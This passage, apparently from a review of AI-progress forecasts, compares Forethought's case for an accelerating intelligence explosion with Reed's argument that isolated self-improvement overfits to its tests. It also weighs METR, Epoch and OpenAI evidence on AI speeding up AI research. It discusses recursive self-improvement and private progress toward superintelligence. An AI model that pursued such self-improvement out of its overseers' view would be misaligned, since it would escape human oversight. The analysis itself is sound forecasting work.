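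New methods would create a further problem, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Current models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. A few papers by the AI wouldn't be enough, because models learn so slowly from small amounts of text. Unless the AI first wrote a large and varied collection of examples, it would work less well with the new method than with the old one, and could fall back below human researchers.

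According to Forethought, these data problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the example with steps of 10, 8 and 6.4 months, making each step 50% longer gives 15, 12 and 9.6 months. The whole explosion then takes 75 months instead of 50, but each step still takes 80% as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

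The arithmetic is right if data shortages lengthen every step by the same factor. That factor may grow if each new method is further from anything people have written about. Growth of 25% per step would exactly cancel the acceleration in this example, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and faster growth would make each step longer than the last. Forethought gives reasons to expect the factor to be constant or the effect to be temporary, but no one has measured it. The argument also assumes that the steps would get shorter without data shortages, so it can show that these shortages need not prevent acceleration, but not that acceleration will happen. Forethought says that a shortage of computing could very plausibly block the explosion.

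#### The algorithm that nobody has yet

In the third stage, AI learns the economy's remaining jobs, which depends on a learning algorithm about as data-efficient as a person. Forethought expects this algorithm to come from better training methods, better learning in context, practice data that the AI generates, or something entirely new. It admits that training methods for language models may not have become much more data-efficient so far, which is Patel's complaint.

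An inefficient learner can discover an efficient one, as evolution did through an enormous amount of trial and error. The search would take time, though, because the AI has to run learning algorithms to compare them. If each trial takes a week, 3,000 trials spread across 100 computing clusters take 30 weeks.

An algorithm that AI develops on digital tasks might also work in a factory or a hospital. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Transformers were first used on text and now also process images and sound, and people can learn string theory with a capacity for learning that evolved among hunters. But these are famous successes, and methods that didn't spread to other domains are easier to forget. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the self-distillation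 method that did best at shopping reduced one model's success on household tasks to nearly zero. Forethought proposes that the AI develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or government IT systems, and keep only what carries over. This test would probably catch a failure like the one on household tasks.

Forethought thinks that once such an algorithm exists, collecting real-world data would be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, that would give more than 300 years of experience per occupation. But none of the recordings would follow a project for longer than four months. A building contractor or a head teacher often finds out only years later whether a decision was good, and recording more people doesn't shorten that wait. Companies may also refuse to hand over data that gives them an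 advantage, though Forethought expects competition and exclusive contracts to overcome this. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion.

### Skills that need real practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests and then do badly outside the data centre.

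Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, has said that an engineer spends about a week building each one to fix one weakness in a frontier model. At that rate, a hundred engineers would need 30 weeks to fix 3,000 weaknesses. Reed reasons that developers wouldn't need to work through weaknesses one by one if training on a few tasks made models good at everything.

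For most skills, AI companies don't have anything for their models to practise on. The internet is full of programs, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to write it. But the internet has few complete records of negotiations, though it has plenty of advice about them. Reed compares training on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more data-efficient algorithm doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

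Simulation may not help either. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, and an isolated AI would have only the graders to rely on. Some information also exists only once people act. Nobody knows whether customers will buy a product at a given price until someone offers it to them, so the answer isn't available to a simulator. Reed describes spending weeks planning strategies for a twelve-hour board game, but the other players made the plans useless within about five minutes.

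Missing data is a bigger problem for a system that must be fully trained before it starts work than for one that learns from a few attempts, because the second can collect its own data on the job. An agent that needs 3,000 sales calls to become competent would lose many customers while learning. One that needs 20 would still have to practice, but it would be useful within days.

Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that an isolated AI could develop such a learner, because it would lack a realistic variety of problems to test the learner on. The main disagreement between Reed and Forethought is therefore whether a learning method that AI selects on digital tasks will also work on messy real ones. Astra's quick learning of the games in ARC-AGI-3 slightly supports Forethought, but customers are much less predictable than those games. A better test would be to apply a learning method developed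 using only code, maths and games to a job with slow and unreliable feedback, and compare the number of attempts it needs with the number a new employee needs.

Even Forethought's account includes a period of real-world learning at the end, and Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible. Forethought and Reed disagree mostly about how long that period would last and whether AI companies could get most of the way to superintelligence in private.

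### What the measured trends leave open

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon. As defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, a model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take human professionals an hour. In March 2025, the doubling time over the previous six years was about seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. At the newer rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier one.

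METR's time horizon trend holds up fairly well to scrutiny. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might be as short as 12 or as long as 62. At the current pace, though, an error of that size would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

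The time-horizon curve doesn't measure data efficiency. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which don't show how many attempts a model practised on before the test. Each new model may also have more parameters, more training data, more reinforcement learning and a better harness than the last. The curve would look the same whether progress came from data, as Patel argues, or from better algorithms. It also compares successive models, each of which took a company months to build, whereas Agent Q's day of practice improved a single agent.

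A shorter doubling time means that progress has accelerated, but a single change in method may be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. A new training method can make progress faster for years without each round of improvement speeding up the next.

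The trend also comes mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some other tasks that METR tried. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the fast gains on software have not yet brought equally fast gains in judgement, which is some evidence that performance on other tasks will not improve as easily.

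#### Research tasks at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

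These figures come from real tasks, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same when researchers increasingly pick tasks that agents are good at, and it will understate the improvement if they hand over harder ones. Agents also used much more computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher's use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November figures, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. The success rate doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of more computing per task, and it doesn't show how much practice the models needed.

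Even when agents complete tasks, the work left to people limits how much research speeds up. If agents do a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is twice as fast when agents do half the work, and ten times as fast when they do 90%. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power to limit progress too. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

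#### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

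A doubling of pace between two periods shows that progress got faster once. To show that each round of improvement speeds up the next, METR would need at least a third period and a way to subtract the effects of extra computing power and new training methods.

Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. The assessment persuaded Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. That would require a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour produces more research even when computing power stays the same, and the extra research makes AI more capable. If a 10% gain in capability led to a further gain of only 9%, it would still help, but each round would bring less than the one before.

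The evidence is strongest for the first link. For the second link, a twofold speed-up rules out the view that limited computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but computing power could still become the limit later, when agents have more ideas than anyone can test. The third link looks slightly stronger than before because reinforcement learning made recent progress easier. Davidson considers continued acceleration far from inevitable, but expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI does all the research, even if it never speeds up again.
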